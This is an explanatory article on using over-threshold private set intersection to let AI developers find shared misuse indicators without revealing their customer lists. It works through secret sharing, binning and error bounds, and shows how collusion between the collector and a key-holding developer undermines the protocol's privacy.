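# Threshold Private Set Intersection for Sharing Incident Indicators Between AI Developers, and Its Collusion Assumptions

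## Why AI developers would pool incident indicators, and what threshold matching offers

Over-threshold multiparty private set intersection (OT-MP-PSI, or over-threshold PSI) is a cryptographic method that compares private lists held by N parties and reveals only the items that appear on at least t of them. In *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2026) built a version for network security. It lets universities and similar institutions find the internet addresses that have contacted several of them, without giving anyone their connection logs.

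AI developers have a similar problem. People who misuse AI models leave traces, such as the email address they signed up with, the IP address they connected from, a payment fingerprint (a code that stays the same whenever someone reuses a card), or a prompt fingerprint (a short code computed from the text of a prompt). A trace that points to misuse is called an indicator. Several developers may hold the same indicator without knowing it, and they could use over-threshold PSI to find out. This use is still a proposal. No AI developer has publicly reported using the method, and the evidence that it works comes from network logs.

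### One abuser, several services

Suppose a fraud gang opens a few accounts at each of six AI services and divides its work among them. Each developer sees a handful of accounts making slightly odd requests, too little to justify an investigation. Nobody can see all six sets of accounts, which together would be recognisable as a single operation.

AI companies have found abusers who work across several services. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a threat report published that October, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly disrupting actors who appeared to use several AI models. An influence operation of probable Russian origin had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video model. Another group, whose accounts wrote in Chinese, used ChatGPT to help automate phishing and planned to run the result on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to Axios' *Foreign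 adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI also confirmed that an actor it had already disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently flagged in a threat report. The public connection between the two cases came only after both companies had looked at the actor. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform" and not always limited to one AI model.

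These individual cases don't establish how many abusers turn up at two, three or five developers. Matching also finds overlap only among the companies that take part. In the phishing case the second model was DeepSeek, so a scheme among American developers would not have detected that half of the operation.

If AI developers simply compared logs, they would show rivals who their customers are and roughly how large their business is, because most log entries belong to ordinary customers. A list of flagged accounts would also reveal something about what a company's detection systems catch and miss. Privacy law is another obstacle. Arpaci and colleagues point out that the European Union, Canada and California all class IP addresses as personally identifiable information, and that the exceptions for cybersecurity apply only where sharing is strictly necessary.

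Canadian universities have already run into this conflict. CANARIE, which provides their research network, runs an intrusion-detection programme with 106 institutions. Following a rule proposed by Zabarah and colleagues, the programme treats an outside IP address as malicious if it connects to at least t institutions within a set period. The rule caught 95% of the attacks that hit several institutions. But to apply it, CANARIE collects the institutions' logs in readable form, and Arpaci and colleagues write that institutions hesitate to share complete logs because so much of the content is unrelated to any threat. CANARIE can see all of this data, though it needs only the short list of addresses that reached the threshold.

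Speed also matters. Arpaci and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Risk Analytics in which 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day, and more than 40% within an hour. A warning that passes through lawyers and weekly calls would often arrive too late for such attacks. These figures don't show whether abuse of AI services spreads as fast.

The 95% figure does not carry over to AI services either, because holding accounts with three AI developers is normal, while it is unusual for an outside address to connect to a university's internal machines, other than a public service such as its website. If developers entered all their customers, they would mostly find people who use several chatbots, so they would have to enter only items they already had some reason to suspect.

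### What developers share today

AI developers exchange information about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement on sharing safety information. Before that, the Forum had experimented with briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), or OpenAI published a threat report, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

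The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats include possible threat actors, their methods of attack and "cyber-threat indicators". Capabilities of concern are abilities of AI models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in developing biological weapons. The Forum described the scope as narrow and aimed it at major risks to national security and public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and from advanced cyberattacks.

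The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. An IP address behind an attempt to break into a model easily fits that category, but a payment card used to pay for romance-scam scripts fits less well. Developers who wanted to match indicators of everyday fraud might therefore need a wider agreement than the one they have.

The members also accepted limits on how they may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, incident response, safeguards, model evaluations, safety research and fixing a company's own vulnerabilities. Threat detection includes indicators of compromise and profiles of threat actors, "solely for safety and security purposes". Under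 the agreement, a sales team could not lawfully mine a rival's list of suspect accounts for leads. But this protection depends on members keeping to the agreement, because the rule restricts how they use the data without preventing them from seeing it.

As of that brief, sharing was still a pilot among the six members, and the Forum planned to bring in other frontier AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had shared information under the agreement, ranging from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols. These examples are knowledge about attacks and defences. The examples did not include lists of suspect accounts, which are harder to share because some of the people on them are innocent.

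Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, pushed the exchange closer to account data. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum calls distillation adversarial when an outsider does it covertly and against the terms of service to copy a rival's capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research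 institute, described this as a plan the firms had "announced", which is more than Bloomberg's report supports.

Some of this sharing is better documented. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy think tank IAPS, reports that developers exchange such indicators "on an ad hoc basis" and recommends a permanent framework with confidential channels.

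Distillation also shows why a second developer's evidence would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the common techniques, such as asking a model to spell out its reasoning on hard science problems or to explain how it graded an answer. The Forum calls detection "a significant technical challenge" because all of these techniques also have benign uses. Ten thousand such requests may come from a copyist or from a university laboratory. Learning that the same payment card is behind similar suspicious traffic at two other developers would not prove copying, but it would give a developer reason to look harder.

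Much less is public about how members share the data. The Forum has named the members, the categories and the permitted uses, but it describes the mechanism only in general terms. It says that it has built "legal and technical architecture" and that its infrastructure supports "secure, confidential exchange" while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, the Forum's executive director said that it maintains a private information-sharing channel, and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share, above all about distillation (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). None of these documents specifies the format of the data, who can read it once a member has sent it, whether members compare account identifiers, or whether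 they use any cryptographic matching.

In any ordinary sharing channel, a developer has to decide what to disclose before knowing whether anyone else has seen the same thing. This hardly matters for a confirmed attacker, because the developer should send the indicator to everyone so that companies that have not met the attacker yet are warned. But a developer with only a vague suspicion about an account must either name a possibly innocent customer to five competitors or keep quiet. If three developers have the same suspicion and all keep quiet, the abuser carries on. Threshold matching is meant for these weak suspicions. It lets each developer check whether others share its suspicion, and it discloses nothing readable about the customer if they don't.

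### Who learns what

Private set intersection (PSI) protocols let parties learn which items their sets have in common and nothing about the other items. In the simplest case, two parties each enter a list, and both learn which entries the lists share.

Comparing hashes takes less computation than PSI, but it doesn't keep IP addresses private. Each developer would run its items through the same public hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code, and the developers would look for matching codes, since equal items give equal codes. But IPv4, the older and still common type of IP address, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone who receives the codes can hash every address and look up which ones are present. PSI protocols have to be built to prevent this guessing attack.

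In over-threshold PSI, the participants choose a number t, and the protocol reveals an item only if at least t of them hold it. This is a middle option between the two obvious ways to extend PSI to six developers, neither of which serves the purpose. If the developers compute only the items common to all six lists, they miss an abuser who has skipped even one developer. If they run two-party PSI in pairs, they need 15 runs, and each pair learns every item it shares, including the accounts of someone wrongly flagged by both.

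Written out, with S₁, S₂, …, S_N for the participants' sets, the protocol finds

I = {s : s belongs to at least t of the sets S₁, …, S_N}.

Nobody receives I as a whole, however, unless they happen to hold every item in it. In the design by Arpaci and colleagues the parties get different outputs:

- Participant i learns I ∩ Sᵢ, that is, which of its own items reached the threshold. It does not learn who else holds them, or exactly how many others do.
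- The collector is the party that receives everyone's encoded sets and looks for matches (papers also call it the aggregator). For each matched item it learns a row of N zeros and ones, with a one for every participant that holds the item. It does not learn the item itself.
- A participant that never saw a matched item learns nothing about it, not even that it exists.

Secret sharing lets the collector detect that two encoded items are the same without being able to read either. It reveals information only when at least t pieces match.

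Suppose six developers, A to F, use a threshold of t = 3. Between them they have flagged an email address, an IP address, a payment fingerprint and a prompt fingerprint.

| Item | Developers that hold it | What the holders learn | What the collector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A | No match | Nothing |
| IP address | A, B | No match | Nothing |
| Payment fingerprint | B, C, D | Match | B, C and D share an item |
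| Prompt fingerprint | A, B, C, D, E | Match | A, B, C, D and E share an item |

The collector gets two rows, (0,1,1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1,1,0), but can't tell that one represents a payment fingerprint and the other a prompt fingerprint. Developer B learns that its payment and prompt fingerprints matched and that its IP address did not. Developer F, which holds none of the four indicators, learns nothing.

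Participants can still deduce something from these outputs. When B sees a match on the payment fingerprint, it knows that at least t − 1 others hold it, which here means at least two. When A sees no match on the email address, it knows that at most t − 2 others hold it, which here means at most one. A learns the same about the IP address, so it cannot tell that B also holds the IP address while nobody else holds the email address. The method would hide less at t = 2, because the IP address would match and A would know from the failed match on its email address that no other participant had it.

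Choosing t therefore means trading privacy against detection. At t = 3, the protocol never reveals an abuser who works through only two developers. The Canadian tests also used a threshold of three, but an average of 33 institutions took part in each hourly run. With six developers, the same threshold means an abuser must show up at half the group, which is a much stricter requirement.

Developer F held none of the matched items, so the protocol doesn't warn it, although an abuser who has already visited the other five developers may well try F too. To protect F, the developers have to follow the matching with ordinary sharing. Arpaci and colleagues assume that institutions will do this by passing an address on to the others through a threat-sharing platform once they know it has reached the threshold. Developers have a better reason to disclose an item after it has matched than before.

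In the basic protocol, participants also tell each other the sizes of their sets, because everyone has to prepare for M, the size of the largest set. A developer might want to keep its set size private, since the number of accounts it has flagged this week reflects both how much misuse it faces and how closely it monitors for it. Arpaci and colleagues do not treat set sizes as private, but they suggest that participants could agree on M by a process that adds random noise. The noise would have to increase M, because the protocol fails if M is too small, and a larger M makes the protocol slower.

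*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a different protocol, in which one designated participant learns which other participants hold each of its own items that reaches the threshold. This would make it easier for an investigator to contact the other holders, but it would also give one competitor a view of the others' caseloads. For AI developers, that is a strong reason to prefer the version where only the collector sees the pattern of holders and can put them in touch.

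Over-threshold PSI is easily confused with "threshold PSI", which usually means a protocol where the parties learn their common items only if the whole intersection is large enough. Developers A and B in the example have two items in common, the IP address and the prompt fingerprint. Threshold PSI would reveal both items if the threshold were two, but neither if it were three. Over-threshold PSI counts the holders of each item separately, so it reveals the prompt fingerprint, which five developers hold, and hides the IP address, which only two hold. If all six developers ran threshold PSI together, they would learn nothing at any threshold above zero, because no item is on all six lists.

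### Semi-honest parties and collusion

The guarantees about who learns what depend on how the parties behave. Arpaci and colleagues prove theirs for semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol exactly but keep every message they receive and try to infer what they can from them. The protocol is secure if each party could have produced a convincing imitation of everything it saw during the run from only its own input and intended output, because then the messages give it no information beyond that input and output.

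The semi-honest model reasonably describes a company that has signed a contract, expects audits and employs curious engineers, but not one that cheats. A developer could enter an IP address it has never seen to find out whether at least t − 1 others have it on their lists. Arpaci and colleagues note that private set intersection remains open to this attack, called input substitution, even in protocols built to withstand parties who break the rules, since no protocol can check what a company really has in its logs.

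Collusion is a separate danger, in which two or more parties pool their keys, inputs and received messages. Semi-honest parties can do this. The parties need not conspire, because a hacker who breaks into two companies, or a court that orders both to hand over their records, obtains the same material.

No protocol can stop colluders from learning what follows from their combined outputs. Suppose the collector and developer B pool what they know after the run in the example. The collector has told B which positions in B's submission matched, so together they can link the row (0,1,1,1,0,0) to B's payment fingerprint. Both then know that C and D have flagged the same card. Neither was supposed to know this, even though each received its own output properly.

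The greater risk is to items below the threshold, and it depends on the design. Arpaci and colleagues offer two arrangements. In the simpler one, the participants share a secret key, and privacy depends on the collector not colluding with any of them. The other adds key holders, who each hold part of the secret so that nobody holds all of it. It stays secure as long as at least one key holder does not collude with the collector.

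## How one collector finds shared items without reading them

In the simpler of Arpaci and colleagues' two arrangements, the participants agree on a secret key K and keep it from the collector. Each participant then sends the collector one message and gets one reply. This deployment is called non-interactive because creating the shares requires no back-and-forth messages.

In two simpler designs, each developer would also send only one message, containing either plain hashes of its indicators or hashes that depend on a secret key. Plain hashes let the collector guess the indicators. Keyed hashes prevent this but show the collector every overlap between two lists, including those below the threshold.

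### Why hashes are not enough

The guessing attack on plain hashes is very fast. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote in a 2012 post for the agency that a laptop could hash all billion possible Social Security numbers "in less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee". FTC staff later wrote that by 2024 faster computers had cut the search to seconds.

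A high-end gaming graphics card computes about 27 billion hashes a second with SHA-256, a standard hash function, so it could hash every IPv4 address in about a sixth of a second.

To reverse hashed email addresses, an attacker needs only a list of addresses that people use, not every possible address. *Four cents to deanonymize*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy, described a marketing company that charged $0.04 to recover an email address from its hash. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook thereby learned who was seeking counselling. An AI developer acting as collector could similarly hash its own customers' addresses and find every customer whom a rival had flagged.

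A secret key prevents this guessing. In a comment under the 2012 post, Felten wrote that hashed values become inscrutable to outsiders if one hashes the number with a suitable secret and protects that secret. The standard tool is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), which computes a code from an item and a key. If all the developers use the same key K, equal items still give equal codes, but a collector without K can't compute the codes of its guesses.

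The collector can still see which codes are equal. In the example with six developers and a threshold of three, A and B have both flagged one IP address. The collector would find the same code on both lists and know that A and B share a suspect, even though the item is below the threshold. It would also learn from the full lists how many suspects each pair of developers shares and how many each developer alone has flagged. Arpaci and colleagues reject keyed hashes for this reason. They need codes that the collector can match only when it has at least t of them for the same item.

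### One polynomial for each item

Secret sharing has this property. The best-known version, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the number of points needed to determine a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. Fewer points leave many polynomials possible.

In Shamir's scheme, someone who wants to split a secret number V chooses random coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, and forms the polynomial

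P(x) = V + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₍t−1₎x^(t−1).

Person i receives the value P(i) as a share. Any t people can combine their shares to work out the polynomial and its value at x = 0, which is V. People with only t − 1 shares learn nothing about V, because every value of V is still equally likely. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number q, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder on division by q.

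*Practical Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Akhavan Mahdavi, Humphries and colleagues, 2020) turns this scheme into a test for equal items. It sets V, normally the secret, to a publicly known 0. If combining t shares gives 0, the collector can conclude that they come from the same item.

For this to work, every developer with the same item must use the same polynomial. In the non-interactive deployment, each developer computes the coefficients by applying HMAC with the key K to the item to get c₁, then to c₁ to get c₂, and so on until it has t − 1 coefficients. Developers B, C and D, which have all flagged the same card, arrive at the same polynomial without mentioning the card to each other. As participants 2, 3 and 4, they evaluate it at different points and send P(2), P(3) and P(4).

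A small example shows the test at work. Take q = 101 and t = 3, and suppose that the keyed hash turns some item into the coefficients 17 and 5. The polynomial is P(x) = 17x + 5x². If participants 1, 2 and 4 hold the item, they compute these shares:

- P(1) = 17 + 5 = 22
- P(2) = 34 + 20 = 54
- P(4) = 68 + 80 = 148, which leaves 47 modulo 101

The collector receives 22, 54 and 47 but not the coefficients. It uses a formula called Lagrange interpolation, which gives P(0) as a weighted sum of the shares. The weights depend only on which participants are in the group. Participant i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j, which gives 8/3, −2 and 1/3 for participants 1, 2 and 4. Dividing by 3 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which leaves 1. The weights are therefore 70, 99 and 34, and the collector computes

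70 × 22 + 99 × 54 + 34 × 47 = 8,484 = 84 × 101.

The remainder is 0, so the three shares match. If participant 4 held a different item, with a share of 60, the sum would be 8,926 and the remainder 38, so the shares would not match.

If only participants 1 and 2 hold the item, the collector has 22 and 54 and cannot tell them from two unrelated numbers, because any two numbers these participants might send fit exactly one pair of coefficients. This is how the protocol hides the IP address that only A and B have flagged. Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues prove the general result for their own version, in which a key holder helps create the shares. No feasible computation can distinguish t − 1 shares of one item from random numbers, while t shares are enough for the test.

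Once it has a match, the collector can recover the whole polynomial. In the example, it would find the coefficients 17 and 5, and could calculate that participant 6 would have sent 80 if it held the item too. But the coefficients are outputs of a keyed hash, so the collector can't work out the item from them without K. A collector that got K from even one developer could go back to guessing items.

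### Putting the shares into bins

The shares arrive without labels, so the collector doesn't know which of B's shares to test against which of C's and D's. It could test every combination of one share from each of t participants. With N participants and M items each, that takes C(N, t) × M^t tests, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t participants out of N. For six developers with 10,000 items each and t = 3, that is 20 trillion tests, and ten times as many items would mean a thousand times as many tests. For an average hourly run in the Canadian tests, where the largest of the 33 sets had about 144,000 addresses, trying every combination would take more than 500 years at a billion tests a second.

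Engineers who design error-correcting codes face a similar problem. They have to find a polynomial that passes through enough points in a set where some of the points are wrong. They have fast algorithms for this, but Arpaci and colleagues explain that these can fail here because an item may have enough holders to reach the threshold t but too few for the algorithm to find its polynomial.

The collector therefore needs a hint about which shares to compare, and the hint must not reveal overlaps below the threshold. Akhavan Mahdavi and colleagues had the participants sort their shares into numbered bins with a hash function, so that equal items land in bins with the same number. The participants also added dummy shares until all bins were equally full, to hide how many real items each bin held. Binning narrows the search, but the collector still has to try every combination of shares within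 a bin number. If each bin holds 20 shares, the collector must run 8,000 tests per bin number for each group of three participants.

In the scheme by Arpaci and colleagues, each participant makes a table with tM bins, which is 30,000 bins in the example with 10,000 items and t = 3. A keyed hash assigns every item to a bin, and each bin can hold only one share. The collector therefore runs exactly one test for each bin number and each group of t participants.

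The drawback is that some items don't fit. If B's payment fingerprint and IP address land in the same bin, B can keep only one of them in that table. If B drops the payment fingerprint, the collector has shares of it only from C and D, and two are too few for a match.

Participants use another keyed hash to rank their items, and when items land in the same bin, they keep the one with the lowest rank. Everyone has the same key, so everyone ranks the items in the same order. For example, B, C and D all hold the payment fingerprint and the prompt fingerprint, and if these two items land in the same bin, they do so for all three developers. If each developer chose between them at random, all three would keep the same item only a quarter of the time. With a shared ranking, they always keep the same item unless a third item interferes.

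One table would still miss many matches, so the participants make 20 tables and assign new bins in each. A payment fingerprint that B drops from one table will probably survive in another. A complete run goes as follows:

1. The developers agree on K, t, M and a number r for the run.
2. Each developer goes through its list once for every table. For each item it computes a bin, a rank and a share, and where items collide it keeps the one with the lowest rank.
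3. It fills the empty bins with random numbers and sends all 20 tables to the collector.
4. The collector takes every group of t developers and interpolates their shares, bin by bin, to see whether the result is 0.
5. It sends each developer the positions in that developer's tables where a match occurred.
6. Each developer looks up which of its items it had put there.

The random filler looks the same as real shares, and every developer's tables are the same size, so the collector can't tell how many items a developer has entered.

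The developers hash each item together with the table number and the run number r, so an item has a different polynomial, and therefore a different share, in each table. If the share were always the same, the collector would see one number recur across a developer's tables and could tell that it wasn't filler. The run number stops the collector from recognising last week's shares in this week's tables.

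In the example with six developers, there are 20 groups of three, 30,000 bins and 20 tables, so the collector runs 12 million tests instead of 20 trillion. The number of tests now grows in proportion to M, so ten times as many items need only ten times as many tests. Each developer sends 600,000 numbers, or roughly 5 megabytes.

### How often the tables miss a match

The number of tables is calculated from the probability that a match gets lost. The worst case is an item that exactly t participants hold, because all of them must keep it for the match to be found. The item's rank is a number p between 0 and 1, where 0 is the best rank.

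Any other item in a participant's set pushes this one out if it lands in the same bin and has a better rank. The chance of the same bin is 1/(tM), and the chance of a better rank is p, so the chance of both is p/(tM). A participant has at most M items, so the item survives in its table with a probability of at least

(1 − p/(tM))^M ≈ e^(−p/t).

All t holders must keep the item for the collector to find the match. The probability of that is at least (e^(−p/t))^t = e^(−p), and the table therefore misses the match with a probability of at most 1 − e^(−p). The rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so Arpaci and colleagues take the average over p:

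∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−p)) dp = 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Multiplying the t probabilities assumes the participants' sets are unrelated, but the bound also holds if they overlap. Together, the t participants have at most tM other items that could get in the way. Each does so with probability p/(tM), so the probability that none does is again about e^(−p).

The tables have tM bins because with only M bins and t = 3, the same calculation gives an average miss probability of up to 68%. The participants also must not set M too low, because a developer with more than M items would have more collisions than the calculation assumes, and the bound would no longer hold.

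A single table can thus miss more than a third of the matches, but adding tables quickly reduces the risk. Arpaci and colleagues aim for a miss probability of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, which is a common standard in cryptography. If every table has its own bins and order, 28 tables are enough, because (1/e)^28 is about 2^(−40.4).

Two changes bring the number down to 20. One is to reverse the order in every second table. An item with a bad rank p in one table then has the good rank 1 − p in the next, so it is unlikely to lose its place in both. For a pair of tables the average miss probability falls from about 0.135 to

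∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−p))(1 − e^(−(1−p))) dp = 3/e − 1 ≈ 0.104.

With this change alone, 26 tables are enough.

The other change uses the bins that would otherwise hold only filler. After placing its items, a participant goes through the list again with a different hash function and the reverse order, and puts items into bins that are still empty. To match in this second round, an item needs an empty bin at all t holders, which has a probability of at least 1/e, and it must also have the best rank among the newcomers there, which has a probability of at least e^(−(1−p)). The chance that a table misses the match in both rounds is at most

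∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−p))(1 − e^(p−2)) dp = 2/e² ≈ 0.27.

The second round alone would reduce the number of tables to 22. With both changes, a pair of tables misses a match with probability at most 0.0614, and ten pairs all miss it with probability at most about 2^(−40.3).

Arpaci and colleagues compared the formulas with a simulation of 10 million trials, using sets of 200 items, a threshold of four and up to ten tables. The number of missed matches stayed well below the calculated limit. With the full 20 tables, misses at the calculated rate of one in a trillion are too rare to observe in a simulation, so that figure relies on the proof.

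The limit applies to each item separately, so if a run contained 1,000 true matches, the chance of losing at least one would be about one in a billion. Developers would be much more likely to lose a match because two of them recorded the same address slightly differently. Changing a single character produces a completely different polynomial.

### How often unrelated items match by chance

The collector can also find a match where there is none. Shares of different items behave like random numbers, which occasionally interpolate to 0. Modulo 101, this would happen once in every 101 tests, so the 12 million tests in the six-developer example would produce about 119,000 false matches.

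The real protocol uses a much larger prime. Arpaci and colleagues chose 2^61 − 1, or about 2.3 × 10^18, partly because computers can calculate remainders for this prime very quickly. A test on shares that don't all come from the same item then gives 0 with a probability of about 4 × 10^(−19). Multiplying this by the number of tests gives the expected number of false matches in a run:

| Method, with t = 3 | Participants | Items each | Tests | Expected false matches |
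|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of shares | 6 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.000009 |
| Every combination of shares | 33 | 144,045 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 7 |
| One-item bins, 20 tables | 6 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^(−12) |
| One-item bins, 20 tables | 33 | 144,045 | 4.7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^(−8) |

The bins therefore improve accuracy as well as speed. For a group the size of the Canadian one, trying every combination would take centuries and produce about seven false matches. With the bins, a year of hourly runs of that size would have less than one chance in 5,000 of producing any false match.

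These figures cover only the risk of treating different items as the same. Three developers may correctly match a card that belongs to an innocent customer if all three flagged that customer by mistake.

### What the collector learns

When more than t developers hold a matched item, the collector builds its row of zeros and ones from several tests. For instance, the five holders of the prompt fingerprint form ten groups of three. In a table where all five have kept the item, all ten groups match in the same bin, and the collector can combine them into the row (1,1,1,1,1,0).

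The collector also learns how many matched items each group of developers shares. If B, C and D had 50 flagged cards in common instead of one, many more bins would match for those three. In the security proof, this is part of the intended output, which has one row for each matched item. A collector that ran the protocol every day would learn which developers attract the same abusers and whether the overlap was growing. Developers may consider this information commercially sensitive, even though it contains no names.

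Arpaci and colleagues prove that a collector without K learns nothing beyond these rows. They show that someone who knows only the rows could forge everything the collector receives. The forger invents a random item for each row and gives it to the developers marked with a one in that row, adds random items until every set has M entries, then picks a random key and builds the tables as usual. The collector couldn't tell the forged tables from the real ones, which is what security against semi-honest parties requires.

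If the developers put all their indicators into the same tables, the collector doesn't learn whether a match is an email address or a card. Using a separate run for each type would reveal this, but the developers might accept that so they can set different thresholds, such as two for payment fingerprints and four for IP addresses.

The list of positions a developer receives can reveal slightly more than which of its items matched, although the proof assumes that the developer could have written the list from that knowledge alone. B may keep its payment fingerprint in a table where C has dropped it, and the collector then finds no match there. B can count how often this happens. If the item matches in nearly every table where B kept it, B has a weak clue that more than three developers hold it, because an item with many holders still matches when one of them drops it.

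### Why a match has to lead to a separate exchange

The collector can't warn developer F about the card that B, C and D have flagged, because it can't read the card. At least one of the three holders has to disclose the card outside the protocol. Arpaci and colleagues suggest doing this through MISP, a free, open-source sharing platform that banks, police forces and national cybersecurity teams already use. MISP can pass new indicators to automated defences, so F could block the card or put it under review before anyone there had read a report.

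The holders also have to explain why they flagged the card, because the protocol compares only the items. B may have linked the card to phishing, while C may only have noticed that several new accounts used it on the same day. Arpaci and colleagues expect the institutions to estimate how serious each threat is after a match, and to use the pattern of past attacks to predict where the attacker will go next. F could justify much stronger action against a card linked to three well-documented phishing cases than against one that three developers had merely found odd.

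## When the collector colludes with a developer, and how key holders limit the damage

In the non-interactive deployment, a single key, K, keeps the collector from reading the shares, and every developer has a copy. Arpaci and colleagues therefore prove the protocol secure against semi-honest parties provided that the collector does not collude with any participant. Developers may pool information among themselves without breaking this condition, because they don't have each other's tables.

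### Why one colluder is enough

Suppose developer F gives K to the collector. Together they can now compute shares for any item, as an honest developer does for the items on its own list. They guess an IP address and hash it with K, the table number and the run number to get its bin and the coefficients of its polynomial. From these they calculate the share that each of the other five developers would have sent if it held that address. Then they check that bin of each developer's table for that share.

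In the earlier example modulo 101, an item had the coefficients 17 and 5. Let this item be the IP address that only A and B have flagged, with a threshold of three. F and the collector would find the following:

| Developer | Share it would send for the guessed address | Number in that bin of its table | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 22 | A holds the address |
| B | 54 | 54 | B holds the address |
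| C | 96 | 31 | No match |
| D | 47 | 70 | No match |
| E | 8 | 15 | No match |

The collector could do nothing with 22 and 54 without K, which lets it calculate the polynomial directly from the guess. The threshold is the number of shares needed to reconstruct an unknown polynomial, so it doesn't protect against someone who already knows the polynomial. A threshold of six would protect A and B no better than a threshold of three, and the colluders would have found the address even if only A had flagged it.

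With the protocol's full-size prime, the colluders could test every IPv4 address against five tables and expect a false hit in about one of every hundred million such searches. They may miss an address in one table because another item occupies its bin, but at t = 3 a table keeps at least 85% of a developer's items on average, and the colluders have 19 more tables to check.

F and the collector can do all this after the run, on their own computers. Both have followed the protocol exactly, so the other developers would see nothing unusual.

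A developer can't act as collector in this deployment, because it would have both K and the tables. Each developer also has to encrypt its upload so that only the collector can open it. Otherwise, a rival that intercepted the tables could read them without the collector's help.

In *SoK*, a review of private set intersection among several parties, Vos, Conti and Erkin consider assuming that a third party won't collude only slightly better than trusting it with the plain lists. They exclude protocols that depend on this assumption because it severely restricts what an adversary can do. The assumption does make protocols faster. Nevo, Trieu and Yanai found in *Simple, Fast Malicious Multiparty Private Set Intersection* that when corrupted parties don't collude, an extremely efficient protocol can find the items that all parties share using only symmetric-key operations, which are fast methods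 such as keyed hashing.

The assumption also becomes harder to defend as a group grows, since each new member has another copy of K. If every developer independently had a 2% chance of leaking K in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 11% for six developers and 49% for 33. The 2% is an illustration, and a leak does harm only if the same party obtains both the key and the tables.

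### How long the guessing takes

With t = 3, the colluders need three keyed hashes, one for the bin and two for the coefficients, to test a guess in one table. Each keyed hash takes up to four basic SHA-256 computations, so a guess takes at most 12. Testing all 2^32 IPv4 addresses then takes at most about 52 billion computations.

Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports hashing speeds that the security company Specops measured. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reached 27.7 billion hashes a second, fast enough to do the hashing for the whole IPv4 range in just under two seconds. Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive data-centre chip for AI, reached 15.1 billion and would need about three and a half seconds. To miss as little as possible, the colluders could check all 20 tables and both bins where an item might be in each, which would take the gaming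 card about 50 seconds. These estimates leave out the time for looking up numbers in the tables, which might make the search several times longer, but it would still take far less than a day.

Email addresses are not much safer. In *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026) obtained more than six million hashed addresses from data brokers. They hashed about 1.7 billion email addresses from data breaches and looked for matches, which identified 88% of the brokers' addresses. Password-cracking techniques raised this to 97%. They also recovered more than half without any breach data, using a precomputed table of made-up addresses that resembled real ones.

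The brokers' hashes had no secret key. Once a developer has given K to the collector, the key no longer protects the hashes from the colluders, and a list of 1.7 billion email addresses is shorter than the list of all IPv4 addresses. The colluders couldn't use a table computed in advance, because the hashes depend on the key and the run number, but hashing the list for a run would take them less than a second.

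A long random identifier would take too long to guess. If a payment company labels each card with a random 128-bit code, a million gaming graphics cards testing guesses at the same rate would need about 5 × 10^15 years to try all 2^128 possible codes. This protection requires all 128 bits to be random. An IPv6 address, the newer kind of IP address, also has 128 bits, but internet providers assign these addresses from known blocks, so an attacker can skip most of the range.

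Randomness protects only codes that the colluders have never seen. If F already has a customer's payment code in its own records, it can test that code against every other developer's tables, and it could do the same with its whole customer database.

### Leaked keys and stored tables

A hacker who steals K from one developer and the tables from the collector can run the same search, even if no one colludes. The two thefts can happen years apart. If the developers use one key for many runs, a later leak exposes every table the collector has kept from those runs. The run number doesn't prevent this, since the collector knows it.

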